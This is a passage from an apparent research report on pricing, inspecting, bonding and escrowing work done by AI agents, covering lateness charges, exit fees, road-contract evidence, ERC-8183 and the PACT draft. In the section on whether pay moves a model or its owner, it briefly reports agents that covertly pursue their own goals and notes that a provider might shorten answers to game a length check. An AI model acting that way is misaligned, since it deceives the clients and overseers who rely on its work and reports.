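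Saig and colleagues calculated such contracts from existing benchmark results. In one case, a provider answered general questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini or GPT-4o. The first look checked only whether the answer was longer than 250 characters. In the inspection, a person compared the answer with one from a reference model, and an answer that won was worth $2 to the client. Under the best contract, the client inspected only short answers and paid $0.47 for those that won, and paid $0.03 for each long answer without inspecting it. This contract made GPT-4o the provider's most profitable choice and left the client with $1.00 per answer, 14% more than the best contract without this flexibility.

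No provider received these offers. The calculation assumes that a provider can choose a model but cannot adjust its answers to the test. A real provider might respond to the offers by cutting its answers to 250 characters.

In the other case, the provider chose among six OpenAI models to fix software bugs from SWE-Bench. The client ran two tests and could then run eight more. When tests were cheap, the best contract called for the eight extra tests after two passes. As tests became more expensive, it called for them only after two failures, which are rarer with a capable model, and eventually not at all.

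Another way to save is to inspect at random. Suppose the main provider can pay $10 for an inspection that always reveals whether the extraction agent was careful. Inspecting every job and paying $18 for careful work costs $28 per job. The provider could instead inspect one job in a hundred and pay $1,800 if that job was careful and nothing otherwise, for an average cost of $18.10 per job. Inspecting one in a thousand and paying $18,000 would be cheaper still. Saig and colleagues prove that rarer inspections with larger payments always cost less, so no scheme is the cheapest. In practice, few clients could make such large payments, and the extraction agent's owner would refuse the job if even slightly averse to risk.

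They restore a sensible answer by requiring, for instance, that an inspection can only lower the pay. The main provider would then pay $18 unless an inspection found carelessness, and would have to inspect two thirds of jobs to make care worthwhile. The average total, including inspections, is $24.67 per job. Inspecting only half would raise the fee to $24 and the average total to $29. But once the agent has done careful work, the main provider saves $10 by skipping the inspection. An agent that expects this has no reason to take care, so a program that neither side controls should probably choose at random which jobs to inspect.

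### Whether pay moves the model or its owner

All these calculations assume that someone on the provider's side compares profits and acts on the result. The owner receives the payment and chooses the model and its token budget, so a better contract can change these hidden choices even if the model has no information about the contract. The model can affect other choices, such as whether to reopen a source page when a price looks odd. It will respond to a bonus only if its instructions mention one or its training makes it pursue profit.

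Language models can respond to pay when someone describes it to them. In *The AI Agent's Dilemma* by Kirshner, Pan and Wu (2025), models played both client and provider in a repeated game with hidden effort. The client chose among incentive, trust and bonus contracts, and the provider chose how much costly effort to make. According to Malenfant's summary of the study, the models preferred enforceable incentive contracts to those based on trust, and more deliberation moved them closer to what theory predicts for rational players.

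Sreenivas and Larson also replaced their learning program with three larger language models, told them to maximise profit and showed them their 20 most recent results. All three chose the stronger model more often as the share rose, but two chose it too often when the share was low. All three also spent too few tokens to maximise profit.

Models differ in how closely they follow their own payoff. Malenfant tested whether a model would pay for a safety check that mainly benefited another agent, while varying the model's share of the team's reward. GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched between paying and not paying near the share at which the check became profitable for them. Claude Opus 4.8 also changed its behaviour near that point, but still paid in 46% of the decisions where the check cost it more than it gained. Fable 5 paid in 98% of such decisions. All four understood the payoffs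 almost perfectly, and in their explanations Opus and Fable sometimes acknowledged the loss but gave priority to preventing an unsafe choice. The payoffs were points in a prompt rather than money that anyone received, so the test shows how models treat a stated objective.

An owner can partly decide how an agent responds to pay, by choosing between such models or training one to behave differently. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, found that GPT-4o cooperated too much and responded little to incentives, while the reasoning model o3-mini came closer to maximising its payoff. They propose fine-tuning to give an agent chosen preferences.

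The owner cannot fully control the agent. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) argues that nobody can be sure what an AI agent is optimising, because its training rewards are incomplete in the same way as contracts. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) cites evidence that some agents covertly pursue their own goals. Paying the owner more would not directly change such an agent's goals, but it would give the owner more reason to test the agent and replace it if necessary.

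The main reason to think that pay influences the owner is that the owner receives the money and controls the settings. None of these experiments observed a real owner changing models after a client changed the pay, so how strongly owners respond is still unknown. Even so, the main provider should base its fee on the $12 that the extraction agent's owner can save through carelessness. A model that works carefully regardless of pay offers little protection if the owner can replace it unnoticed. The main provider could safely offer less only if it could verify that such a model did the work.

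## Pricing lateness and withdrawal

The order for the product table sets a deadline of 18:00 and ends at 21:00, but it sets no price for a table delivered between those times or for withdrawing from the deal. A provider that has fallen behind or received a better offer will compare what it would earn from each option, so the client should set both prices before work starts.

### No pay, a charge or a bonus

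The harshest term is no pay after the deadline. Suppose that at 17:00 the provider realises the table will be ready at 19:00 and finishing it will cost another $20. If the provider can't speed up, it will stop work, and the client will lose a table still worth $140. If it can speed up, it will pay as much as $80 to save an hour that is worth $20 to the client. The client's threat not to pay is also hard to believe, because at 19:00 the client would rather pay something for the table than go without it. This term suits work that is worthless when late, such as a bid for an auction that closes at 18:00.

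An hourly charge for lateness gives the provider a reason to finish a late table. If the charge equals the client's loss of $20 an hour, the provider will hurry only when saving an hour costs less than $20. It will spend $12 on extra computing to save an hour, but if the computing costs $25, it will deliver late and pay the charge. The client gains $60 either way, because the delay lowers the table's value and its price by the same amount.

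| Charge per hour | Joint cost if saving the hour costs $12 | Joint cost if saving the hour costs $25 |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $20 (provider is late) | $20 (provider is late) |
| $20 | $12 (provider hurries) | $20 (provider is late) |
| $50 | $12 (provider hurries) | $25 (provider hurries) |

With a late charge of $50 an hour, the provider spends $25 to prevent a $20 loss to the client. It will also quote a higher price, because if 5% of its tables are late, by two hours on average, it expects to pay $5 per order in charges instead of the $2 it would pay at $20 an hour. Since the client now gains $30 from every hour of delay, it has little reason to answer the provider's questions quickly.

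A lateness charge does not reward the provider for finishing before 18:00. If the client could use the table from 16:00 and each hour gained was worth $20, a bonus of $20 an hour would extend the same rule. The provider would then receive $140 at 16:00, $100 at 18:00 and $60 at 20:00. If the client can't use the table before 18:00, a bonus for early delivery wastes money.

### Evidence from road building

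The best field evidence on these terms comes from road building, where slow work delays commuters. California's highway department awards some contracts by adding a charge for each day the contractor says it will need to the bid price, and the lowest total wins. Applying this rule to the table, with a charge of $20 for each hour after noon, gives a $100 bid for 18:00 a score of 100 + 6 × 20 = 220. A $110 bid for 17:00 scores 110 + 5 × 20 = 210 and wins.

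Lewis and Bajari (2011), in *Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives*, compared otherwise similar projects that the department awarded between 2003 and 2008. Contractors finished 30–40% faster under the scored design, and the gain to commuters exceeded the increase in procurement costs. Using a model of how contractors enter and bid, Lewis and Bajari estimate that applying the best version of this design to every contract would have produced a net gain of nearly 22% of total contract value, or $1.14 billion.

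The completion date in a winning bid is only a forecast. *Uncertainty in Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives* (Gao, Zhang and Zhao) shows that the scored design is no longer efficient once the actual date differs from the bid. It estimates that a suitable "lane rental", a charge for each day the contractor occupies the road, would have cut the total cost to society by 43% on average.

The Minnesota study, *Moral Hazard, Incentive Contracts and Risk* (Lewis and Bajari, 2011), shows how contractors respond during the work. It covers 466 contracts from 1996 to 2005, with an average value of $1.2 million and an average deadline of 37 working days. State engineers recorded the weather, delays and hours worked every day. Contractors owed a fixed sum for each day late, which depended only on the size of the contract.

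Lewis and Bajari predicted the hours each project would need from what was known beforehand, then checked whether contractors sped up when a job turned out to be bigger. Contractors sped up only a little, lengthening their working day by about five to eight minutes for each extra hour of work per scheduled day. Completion dates bunched at the deadline, with 11% of projects finishing exactly on time, 55% early and 34% late. Contractors have a reason to catch up when they are slightly behind, but not to stay ahead when they are slightly early.

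Doubling the daily charge was associated with a roughly 20% lower probability of finishing late, but the study had no natural experiment to establish that the charge was the cause. Engineers often waived the charge, usually once drivers could use the road safely, and applied it to only 24% of late projects.

Lewis and Bajari then simulated other terms, using 87 contracts for which they had estimated the cost of traffic delays. The net gain below is the benefit to commuters minus the contractor's cost of working faster, compared with no charge.

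| Terms | Average working days | Net gain per contract |
|---|---|---|
| Existing charge after the deadline, often waived | 37.8 | $27,000 |
| Existing charge, always applied | 35.8 | $59,000 |
| Existing charge, always applied, with a 10% earlier deadline | 35.1 | $71,000 |
| 10% of the traffic cost per day after the deadline | 36.3 | $89,000 |
| 10% of the traffic cost per day from the first day | 30.6 | $293,000 |

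Charging from the first day did far better because it rewarded contractors for finishing early as well as for catching up. It added little risk, since the standard deviation of the contractor's costs was about $12,000, or a tenth of its profit at a 10% margin. But the last row is the least certain, because Lewis and Bajari had to infer the cost of finishing early from the behaviour of contractors that finished on time or late.

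The direction of these results should carry over to software agents, as long as someone on the provider's side can buy speed and compares its cost with the charge. For example, an owner can pay for faster computing or divide the sources among several copies of an agent. But the size of the effect may be very different. Agents forecast their own runtime badly, and a charge can't speed up a job if the owner learns of the delay only at 18:00. The gains on the roads were also large because the delayed commuters were not parties to the contract. Their loss averaged about $14,000 a day, while the charge averaged about $1,100. A client that orders a table knows its own loss and can charge for it from the start.

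Lewis and Bajari report that California road projects with strong time incentives had no more detected quality violations than other projects, but the contractors worked under inspection. A client that can't inspect the work has less protection against a contractor that cuts quality to save time.

### When speed costs quality

Commercial construction contracts often reward timely completion, but home remodelling contracts rarely do, even though delays are common and disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, attribute this difference to what the buyer can measure. A commercial buyer can specify and monitor quality, but a homeowner can't easily measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. They also mention a simpler explanation, that homeowners often change the design midway, which would void the deadline.

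In one model of contracting, a contractor divides its time between speed, which the client can measure, and care, which the client can't. The burden on the contractor depends only on the total time it spends, and it will do some work willingly for a fixed wage. Any reward for speed makes an hour spent on speed pay better than an hour spent on care, so the contractor stops taking care. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract doesn't reward speed.

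The same conflict can arise with the table. Suppose that at 18:00 the provider could deliver it or spend another hour correcting prices. The errors would cost the client $30 and the delay $20, so the client would prefer to wait. Delivering now earns the provider $100, or nothing if the acceptance test catches the errors. Delivering at 19:00 earns $80. If the test catches the errors with probability q, the provider takes the extra hour only if 80 > 100(1 − q), or q > 20%. A higher lateness charge requires a better test, since at $50 an hour q would have to exceed 50%.

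If a better test is too expensive, the client can lower the lateness charge or separate the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. One agent could extract the records under a lateness charge, while another could check prices for a fixed fee and have no reason to rush.

Lowering the charge removes the reason to sacrifice quality for speed, but it doesn't give the extraction agent's owner a reason to take care, because carelessness would still save the owner $12.

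### Leaving for a fee

At 14:00 the provider might receive an offer so good that it wants to drop the table. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, propose letting either party leave at any time, for any reason, by paying the other a fee stated in the contract. They call this a leveled commitment contract because the fee sets how firmly the contract binds each party. The order could instead list every event that allows a party to leave, but they point out that no such list can cover everything, and that a party may lie about an event that only it can observe.

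In their main example, a client and a provider each expect an outside offer for the same job. The client's offer is equally likely to be any price from 0 to 100, and the provider's any price from 0 to 110. If they wait for these offers, the client pays 50 on average and the provider earns 55, so no binding price suits both. Suppose the two agree on a price of 52.5, with an exit fee of 30 for the client and 20 for the provider, and the provider decides first whether to withdraw.

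If the provider stays, the client will leave when its outside price is below 52.5 − 30 = 22.5, which has a 22.5% chance of happening. It might seem that the provider should leave for any offer above 52.5 + 20 = 72.5. But if it stays and the client leaves, the provider can still take its outside offer b, and it collects 30 instead of paying 20. It should therefore leave only if

b − 20 > 0.225(b + 30) + 0.775 × 52.5,

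which requires an offer above about 87.0. With an offer of 80, the provider stays and hopes that the client will leave. If both have to decide at the same time, both hold back in this way, and a contract may survive even though each would have been better off paying to leave.

Both parties still gain from the contract on average. The client's expected cost falls from 50 to about 45.8, and the provider's expected earnings rise from 55 to about 61.7. More generally, Sandholm and Lesser prove that when outside offers fall within a limited range, exit fees can make both parties better off than any binding contract would. This requires some chance that the client finds a price below what the provider expects to earn elsewhere, or that the provider finds an offer above what the client expects to pay elsewhere.

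One recommendation is that the parties decide whether to withdraw in a fixed order, because the second party then has no reason to hold back and the outcome is easier to predict. Without a fixed order or a trusted third party, each would want to announce its decision last. The parties can avoid this problem by exchanging encrypted decisions first and the keys afterwards.

The example assumes that each party knows the odds of the other's outside offers, and that these offers remain available when the other party leaves. But a client whose provider leaves at 17:00 can't buy the same table elsewhere by 18:00. Sandholm and Lesser suggest fees that rise with time, mainly to stop agents from endlessly leaving and rejoining deals. Rising fees also suit delivery, because the client loses more when the provider leaves later. Suppose that a replacement hired at 14:00 costs $110 and delivers at 19:00.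 The client loses $10 on the price and $20 on the delay, so the provider's exit fee at 14:00 should be $30. Once no replacement can deliver by 21:00, the fee should be $60, the client's whole gain.

The client's exit fee should cover the provider's lost profit of $30 plus whatever the provider has already spent. Once the provider has paid for extraction, the fee is $60.

### Breaking a promise and paying for it

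Suppose the provider has spent nothing by 14:00, and another order would earn it $75. If it pays the $30 fee and leaves, it keeps $45 instead of the $30 it would have earned from the table. The client makes $30 from the replacement and receives the $30 fee, so it still gains $60. If the other order earned $50, the provider would keep only $20 after the fee, so it would stay.

Legal scholars call a breach like this efficient. Courts in common-law countries usually award expectation damages, which leave the victim as well off as if the contract had been performed. If a party can pay these damages and still profit from leaving, its breach makes nobody worse off. A court works out the loss after the breach, while a leveled commitment contract states the fee in advance.

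Critics object that damages rarely cover the whole loss. Victims have legal costs and can't always prove what a delay cost them, and hardly anyone would sue over a $100 table. Another objection is that the provider could ask to be released and share its $15 gain with the client, instead of breaking the promise and keeping all of it. This objection is stronger for software agents because they can negotiate with little effort, though a client that knows about the better offer might hold out for most of the gain. Some critics also regard breach as wrong even when the victim receives full compensation, because the provider promised to deliver, not to choose between delivering and paying. An exit fee in the order largely answers this last objection, since the client has then agreed to give the provider that choice.

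Full compensation can also make the client careless. A client sure of recovering its entire loss may plan an expensive launch for 18:00 without a backup, and it has little reason to look for a cheap replacement. A fixed fee avoids both problems because the client bears any loss above the fee and keeps whatever it saves.

But the parties can set the fee too high, and may do so deliberately to make a rival customer pay more to lure the provider away. Courts may refuse to enforce a sum far above any plausible loss, but a program that holds the money will pay it out anyway.

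### Caps, grace periods and warnings

A cap on the lateness charge should leave the provider enough pay to finish. After extraction, the provider still has to spend $40 on translation and merging. At $20 an hour, the charge reaches $60 when the order ends at 21:00, so the provider receives $40 even for the latest acceptable table. At $50 an hour, the provider receives nothing for a table that is two hours late, and would stop work if it could withdraw for free.

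A lower cap makes the provider less likely to give up, but it also removes the provider's reason to hurry once the charge reaches the cap. With a cap of $40, the provider would pay the same for delivering at 20:00 as at 21:00, although the extra hour would cost the client another $20. A better safeguard is an exit fee that matches the client's loss, so that the provider can't avoid the lateness charge by withdrawing. The client can't deduct this fee from the price of a table it never receives, so it has to take the fee from a deposit.

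A grace period for every delay mostly moves the deadline, because a provider that isn't charged until 18:15 will aim for 18:15. It makes more sense to excuse delays that the provider didn't cause. Minnesota did not count days when bad weather or a design error prevented work, and a state engineer decided which days qualified. Lewis and Bajari found no sign that contractors avoided lateness by obtaining more excused days, although some engineers were more generous than others. For the table, the order could excuse a source site's outage for as long as the request logs show that the site was down, but the provider shouldn't be the one to decide which delays are excused.

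The order should also reward early warning, because a client that expects a delay can prepare for it. Suppose that a warning by 16:00 would let the client reschedule its launch, which costs $4 but halves the loss from lateness to $10 an hour. The order could then charge the provider $4 for a warning and $10 for each hour of lateness, compared with $20 an hour without a warning. If the provider expects any delay to last two hours, a warning cuts its lateness charge from $40 to $20 when the table is late. The provider will therefore give a warning when the chance of lateness is above 20%, which is also when rescheduling is worth its cost to the client. Without the $4 charge, the provider would send a warning with every order.

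This only works if the provider notices it is behind, and the models Lin and colleagues tested were slow to do so. The order should therefore tie the duty to an event that software can detect. For instance, if the extraction agent has not delivered its records by 15:30, the provider's system should notify the client automatically, whatever the agent predicts.

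## Holding payment in escrow and requiring a bond

A provider will work for a fee only if it expects to be paid, and an exit fee deters nobody if the client can't collect it. Escrow and bonds solve both problems by taking the money before work starts.

Putting the $100 for the product table into escrow at noon shows the provider that the client has the money and can't withhold it once the evaluator accepts the table. If the evaluator rejects the table, the client gets the $100 back. Escrow can also enforce a lateness charge. If the table is delivered at 20:00, the escrow holder pays the provider $60 and returns $40 to the client.

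If the provider leaves at 17:00 without delivering the work, escrow returns the client's $100 but does not compensate it for the $60 it would have gained. Under escrow, the extraction agent can also lose only its fee, which is too little to deter careless work if the main provider catches fewer than 40% of careless jobs.

If the evaluator refuses the work after the provider has sent the table to the client, the client gets its money back and still has a copy of the table. The provider can avoid this by sending the table only to the evaluator until the payment is released.

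### How ERC-8183 works

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, February 2026) is a draft standard for escrow on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. It describes a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that can hold and pay out money. Each job has a client, a provider and an evaluator. The evaluator can be an outside party, another program or the client itself.

The client creates a job for the table at noon, names the provider and evaluator, and sets the job to expire at 21:00. The client and provider agree on a price of $100, which the client deposits. At 17:50 the provider submits a reference to the table, such as a cryptographic fingerprint of the file. The file stays off the blockchain. The evaluator approves the work, and the contract pays the provider $100 minus any fees.

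| State | Permitted move | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Client deposits the price | Funded |
| Open | Client cancels | Rejected, with nothing to refund |
| Funded | Provider submits work | Submitted |
| Funded | Evaluator refuses the job | Rejected, client refunded |
| Submitted | Evaluator approves | Completed, provider paid |
| Submitted | Evaluator refuses | Rejected, client refunded |
| Funded or Submitted | Anyone claims the refund after expiry | Expired, client refunded |

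Once the client has paid, it can't withdraw the money on its own before expiry, which protects a provider that has started work. If the provider gives up early, the client doesn't have to wait for expiry, because the evaluator can refuse a funded job before the provider submits anything.

The core contract pays the whole price or none of it, so it can't apply a lateness charge. It also holds no bond from the provider. Developers can add both with a hook, a separate program that the contract calls before and after most steps. One example hook in the draft takes tokens from the provider when it submits work and returns them if the evaluator refuses the work. A hook for bonds could take a deposit in a similar way, but keep it after a refusal.

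Hooks carry a risk for the provider because the client chooses them. A hook that always fails would block submission and approval until the job expired. The client could then take its refund, which no hook can block. The sample code in the draft accepts only hooks that an administrator has approved. A provider should still refuse a job whose hook it doesn't recognise.

### Gaps in the timing

ERC-8183 has a single time limit for both the work and its evaluation. Suppose the client sets the job to expire at 18:00, the deadline for the table. The provider submits the table at 17:50 and the evaluator needs an hour, but at 18:00 anyone can send the $100 back to the client. The provider can then go unpaid despite submitting on time. The parties might prefer to treat an hour's silence from the evaluator as acceptance, but under ERC-8183 silence leads to a refund.

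An expiry time of 21:00 gives the evaluator three hours to check a table delivered on time, but only ten minutes to check one submitted at 20:50. A later expiry time would give the evaluator more time, but would also let the provider submit later. The parties need separate time limits for submission and evaluation, which a hook or the evaluator would have to enforce.

The sample code also doesn't stop late work, because it doesn't check the time when the provider submits or the evaluator approves. If the job expires at 21:00 and nobody claims the refund, the provider can submit the table at 21:30 and still receive the full $100 if the evaluator approves it. The outcome after expiry depends on whose transaction reaches the blockchain first, so the client should have software that claims the refund as soon as the job expires.

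The code also differs from the draft's text on payment. Under the text, the client must state the price it expects to pay, and the deposit fails if the price has changed. The sample code omits this check and lets only the provider set the price. A provider could therefore raise the price just before the client pays, up to the amount the client has authorised the contract to take.

### One evaluator and no appeal

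A dishonest evaluator can approve or refuse anything the provider submits. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest reputation or stakes for valuable jobs, but the draft has no dispute procedure, and every decision is final. If the client is its own evaluator, it can refuse a good table and recover its $100. The provider then has little more protection than if it had agreed to be paid after delivery.

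An outside evaluator is instead biased toward approving, because the sample code pays the evaluator only when it approves. With a 2% fee, it earns $2 for approving the table and nothing for refusing it after the same checks, so a careless evaluator would approve everything without looking.

An evaluator under the ERC-8183 standard has no way to abstain. In a forum discussion also titled *ERC-8183*, a developer described an evaluator that approved a job although its software had reported insufficient confidence. Its other options were to refuse the job or let it expire. In the same discussion, the operator of a review service warned that jobs would remain stuck until expiry whenever an evaluator went offline.

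In 2026, Sun, Xiong and colleagues examined 12 payment and agent-commerce systems for *SoK*, a survey of agent infrastructure. They asked whether an honest provider with good work could get it accepted within the job's time and cost limits. None of the systems fully guaranteed this. Four guaranteed it only under additional conditions, four (including ERC-8183) did not guarantee it, and the other four didn't offer acceptance at all. In ERC-8183, a provider has no established alternative if the evaluator refuses to act.

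### Later versions and actual use

The standard is still a draft, and its published text lags behind other versions of the code. The separately maintained reference code, erc-8183, blocks refunds for submitted work until one hour after expiry. This gives a slow evaluator time to finish but doesn't help if the evaluator never responds. The reference code also lets an administrator pause the contract and make an emergency withdrawal, so the parties still have to trust the administrator with their money.

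BNB Chain's *APEX v1 · Design* (2026) reverses the default, so that the provider gets paid if the client does nothing. After the provider submits work, the client has a fixed period to dispute it (three days in the main example). If enough approved voters reject the work in that time, the client gets a refund. Otherwise the provider can collect the payment, even if the client disputed the work. An audit had found that without this rule, a client could block any payment by filing a free dispute and waiting for the refund.

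The same design rejects submissions made too late for the whole dispute period to fit before expiry. If the job for the table expires at 21:00 on Friday, the provider has to submit it by 21:00 on Tuesday. This enforces the end of the order, but a client whose provider never delivers has to wait until Friday for its $100. The provider must also collect before Friday's expiry, or the client can still take the money back. If too few voters take part, the provider gets paid even for bad work.

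Proposed changes to ERC-8183 would allow payment in stages. The crypto exchange OKX announced the plan in *Co-authoring ERC-8183, the open standard for agent commerce*, and the developer yongqjn (2026) submitted code for it in *feat*, which was still awaiting approval in June. A provider could claim part of the price while the job is funded, and a later refund would cover only the remainder. This could handle late delivery if the provider claimed $60 for the table at 20:00 and the evaluator approved the claim and then closed the job, returning $40 to the client.

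There is little evidence of how much anyone uses ERC-8183. One participant in the *ERC-8183* forum welcomed a project as the first production deployment they knew of. Most of the escrow activity on record comes from Virtuals, a platform that helped write the standard but already had its own escrow system. RNWY (2026), an index of agent activity, counted 3,230,772 jobs there up to March 2026, with 2,091 addresses offering work. RNWY's job count is nearly eight times the count for the same blockchain in ASPERN's *Where agents are being paid*. Neither source explains the difference or reports how many jobs used ERC-8183. RNWY's count ends only weeks after the ERC-8183 draft appeared, so most of its jobs must have used Virtuals' older system.

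ASPERN also counts 29,002 escrows between agents on the Cardano blockchain since June 2025. All but 140 have closed, but the count doesn't show how many ended in payment and how many in a refund.

### How large the bond must be

A bond lets a provider lose more than its fee. Suppose the extraction agent deposits a bond B, which it gets back if its records pass the check and forfeits if they fail. Its fee is w, careful work costs it c, and carelessness saves it g. Careless work fails the check with probability q, the detection probability, and careful work fails with probability r, the false rejection rate. Both probabilities depend on how the evaluator checks the work.

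On average, the agent earns

(1 − r)w − rB − c if it is careful, and

(1 − q)w − qB − c + g if it is careless.

Careful work pays at least as well when

(q − r)(w + B) ≥ g,

so the smallest sufficient bond is

B = g/(q − r) − w,

or zero if this is negative. In the example, w is $30, c is $18 and g is $12.

| Detection probability q | False-rejection rate r | Bond needed | Average profit from careful work |
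|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | $0 | $12 |
| 0.25 | 0 | $18 | $12 |
| 0.10 | 0 | $90 | $12 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | $30 | $9 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | $50 | $4 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | $210 | $0 |

A bond can replace a higher fee because the agent's incentive to work carefully depends only on the sum of the two. With q at 0.25 and r at 0.10, a $50 bond lowers the necessary fee from $80 to $30 and the average payment for careful work from $72 to $27. With the bond, the agent still makes an average profit of $4.

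A bond can't make up for a check that barely distinguishes good work from bad. In the last row, a careful agent expects false rejections to cost it so much that it only breaks even, and it would turn the job down if they were any more frequent. If the check rejects good and bad work equally often, no bond is large enough. Improving the check is often better than raising the bond, because it also protects honest providers.

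Bonds can also deter providers that can't do the work reliably. Suppose an extraction agent has only a 60% chance of passing even when it takes care. Without a bond it would break even, but with an $18 bond it would lose an average of $7.20, so it should refuse the job. However, agents tend to overestimate their chance of success. If this agent estimates its chance at 90%, it will expect to earn an average of $7.20 and post the bond anyway.

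*AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system for governing markets of agents, also calculates a minimum stake from the chance of detection, using different probabilities for different checks and kinds of cheating. For manipulated timing, they range from about zero to 0.67 with timeout detection and more than 0.90 where delays are visible. The calculation also accounts for providers that collude to avoid detection. These probabilities are design assumptions, so a market would have to measure its own before relying on the resulting stakes.

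Each job needs its own bond. Suppose the extraction agent uses a single $18 deposit to back ten jobs and is careless on all of them. It saves $120 and loses an average of $75 in fees and $17 of its deposit, so it gains $28 on average by being careless. The bond should also grow with the size of the job. *Tempting the Agent* points out that a good reputation can attract larger payments, which increases both the value of preserving it and the temptation to exploit it.

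### What bonds cost

Tying up money costs little for a provider that already has it. At an interest rate of 10% a year, an $18 bond costs about half a cent a day. An owner that completes 1,000 extraction jobs a day, with each bond held for three days, needs $54,000 in deposits. That costs about $15 a day in interest, compared with $12,000 in profit from careful work.

The larger problem is that bonds tie up money. An owner with $100 can post five $18 bonds at once, but only one $90 bond. If each bond stays locked for three days after delivery, the owner can't use that money for new orders. Weak checks therefore favour large providers, which may not be the most careful. A client can lower the bond for providers with a good record, but newcomers would still need more money.

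Bonds also expose providers to dishonest clients. If the main provider, as the extraction agent's client, controls the check and receives any forfeited bond, it can reject good records, keep its $30 and collect another $18. The extraction agent will post a bond only if it trusts the evaluator, so an independent evaluator is even more important for a bond than for escrow.

### Who should receive a forfeited bond

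The bond formula has no term for the recipient of a forfeited bond. The extraction agent has the same reason to take care whether its $18 goes to the client, the evaluator, a charity or nobody. The choice of recipient does, however, affect everyone else's incentives.

If a forfeited bond goes to the client, it compensates the client for its loss but also gives the client a reason to reject good work. An evaluator that receives the bond has the same incentive. If the contract destroys the bond, nobody profits from rejecting good work, but the client gets no compensation, and nobody earns anything by looking for bad work.

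A sensible compromise is to decide who receives the forfeited bond by the kind of breach. If the provider withdraws or submits nothing, the blockchain's clock is enough to establish the breach, as long as the client supplied its inputs on time. The client can then safely receive compensation for its loss, up to $60 for the table. When an evaluator rejects work for poor quality, its judgement may be wrong or corrupt, so the client could get its payment back and a limited sum for its losses, while the rest of the bond goes to somebody with no influence over the decision.

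### Deposits from both sides

A client can also put up a deposit that it loses if it cheats. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2019) proposes an escrow contract that needs no trusted mediator, in which both the buyer and the seller of a digital good post deposits. The paper models the trade as a game and proves that each party does best by acting honestly at every stage if the other does too.

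Their proof assumes that the digital good is already known and verifiable. This holds for an existing file whose fingerprint both parties can check. The product table doesn't exist when the client orders it, so there is no fingerprint to compare it with. The two deposits alone can't establish whether 98% of its prices are correct.

With an independent reviewer, the client's deposit can still deter false rejections. Suppose the main provider considers refusing good extraction records to save the $30 fee. A review exposes the refusal with probability s, and the main provider then has to pay the fee and loses its own deposit D. Refusing good work doesn't pay when

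s(30 + D) ≥ 30.

If reviews expose half of wrongful refusals, D has to be at least $30. If the main provider would also receive the agent's $18 bond after a successful refusal, the minimum rises to $48. Sending the bond elsewhere therefore reduces the deposit the client needs.

The reviewer can make mistakes too, and an honest client may hesitate to refuse bad work if it could lose its deposit. The client should therefore lose the deposit only when the review finds clear evidence against the refusal. Two deposits and a reviewer also add costs that would be hard to justify for a job worth a few dollars.

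### The PACT draft

*PACT* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a contract format that includes a bond from the start. *PACT* is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Submitting a draft doesn't mean that the IETF endorses it.

A PACT contract must state a deadline, a price, a verification method, the provider's bond and a challenge period. The client's payment goes to a facilitator, a service that holds the money and follows the contract without making judgements. When the provider delivers, the facilitator should normally release the payment immediately. Anyone can then challenge the work during the challenge period by showing that it fails the agreed check. For subjective work, a named arbiter decides.

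If a challenge succeeds, the provider loses its bond. The facilitator first uses the bond to reimburse the challenger's documented costs and pay the challenger a reward, which is limited to a small fraction of the bond. The rest goes to a neutral recipient outside the dispute. Sharma includes the reward because checkers would otherwise have no reason to keep checking, and limits it so that people don't race to file claims and providers don't challenge themselves. A challenger must also put up a stake, which it loses if the challenge fails.

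| | ERC-8183 draft | BNB Chain's version | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the provider gets paid | After the evaluator approves | After the dispute period | On delivery |
| If nobody acts after submission | Client can take a refund at expiry | Provider can collect until expiry | Provider keeps the payment |
| Who can object | Evaluator | Client, with voters deciding | Anyone with a stake |
| Provider's bond | None | None | Required |

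Paying on delivery helps small providers, but it requires a larger bond. After a successful challenge, the facilitator can take back only the money that the provider hasn't spent. If the extraction agent can move its $30 payment where the facilitator can't recover it, the agent risks losing only its bond, and the condition becomes (q − r)B ≥ g. With q at 0.25 and no false rejections, the bond has to be $48 instead of $18.

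A client could also lose its payment even after proving that the work was bad. Most of the bond goes to a neutral recipient, and the client gets only its costs and a small reward if it brought the challenge. The draft would protect clients better if it refunded the price from the bond before sending the rest to the neutral recipient.

In the default auction, bidders offer both a price and a bond, but only the price decides who wins unless the buyer specifies otherwise. A provider that plans to be careless can therefore bid low and offer a tiny bond. Buyers can publish a minimum bond as a percentage of the price, and they could use the bond formula to set it. For the extraction job, an $18 bond is 60% of the fee.

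PACT also allows contracts to form a tree, with bonds at each level of subcontracting. It has an optional insurance field, and insurance could cover some of the risk when a provider can't afford a large bond.

### Cards, platform guarantees and insurance

Most businesses would not use a blockchain to buy a $100 table. If they pay by card and the table never arrives, they can ask their bank to reverse the payment, and the seller can submit evidence of delivery. The seller's payment company usually bears the loss if the seller disappears, so it screens sellers and may hold back some of their income. Card payments therefore provide a way to appeal and a form of bond without a separate deposit for each order.

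Disputes about quality are harder to settle than disputes about missing goods, though, and a payment may be reversed long after delivery. The fixed cost of handling a dispute would exceed the value of most current agent jobs, which pay a few dollars on average, so cards suit the full order for the table better than a small subcontract between two agents.

A platform can instead guarantee the outcome with its own money. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) uses such a guarantee for goods and services that a seller reserves before payment, such as tickets. The seller's reservation and the escrow can expire at different times because they run on separate systems. The platform therefore sets an earlier deadline for telling the seller to issue the goods, following the rule

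t_issue + M < t_h ≤ t_e − δ,

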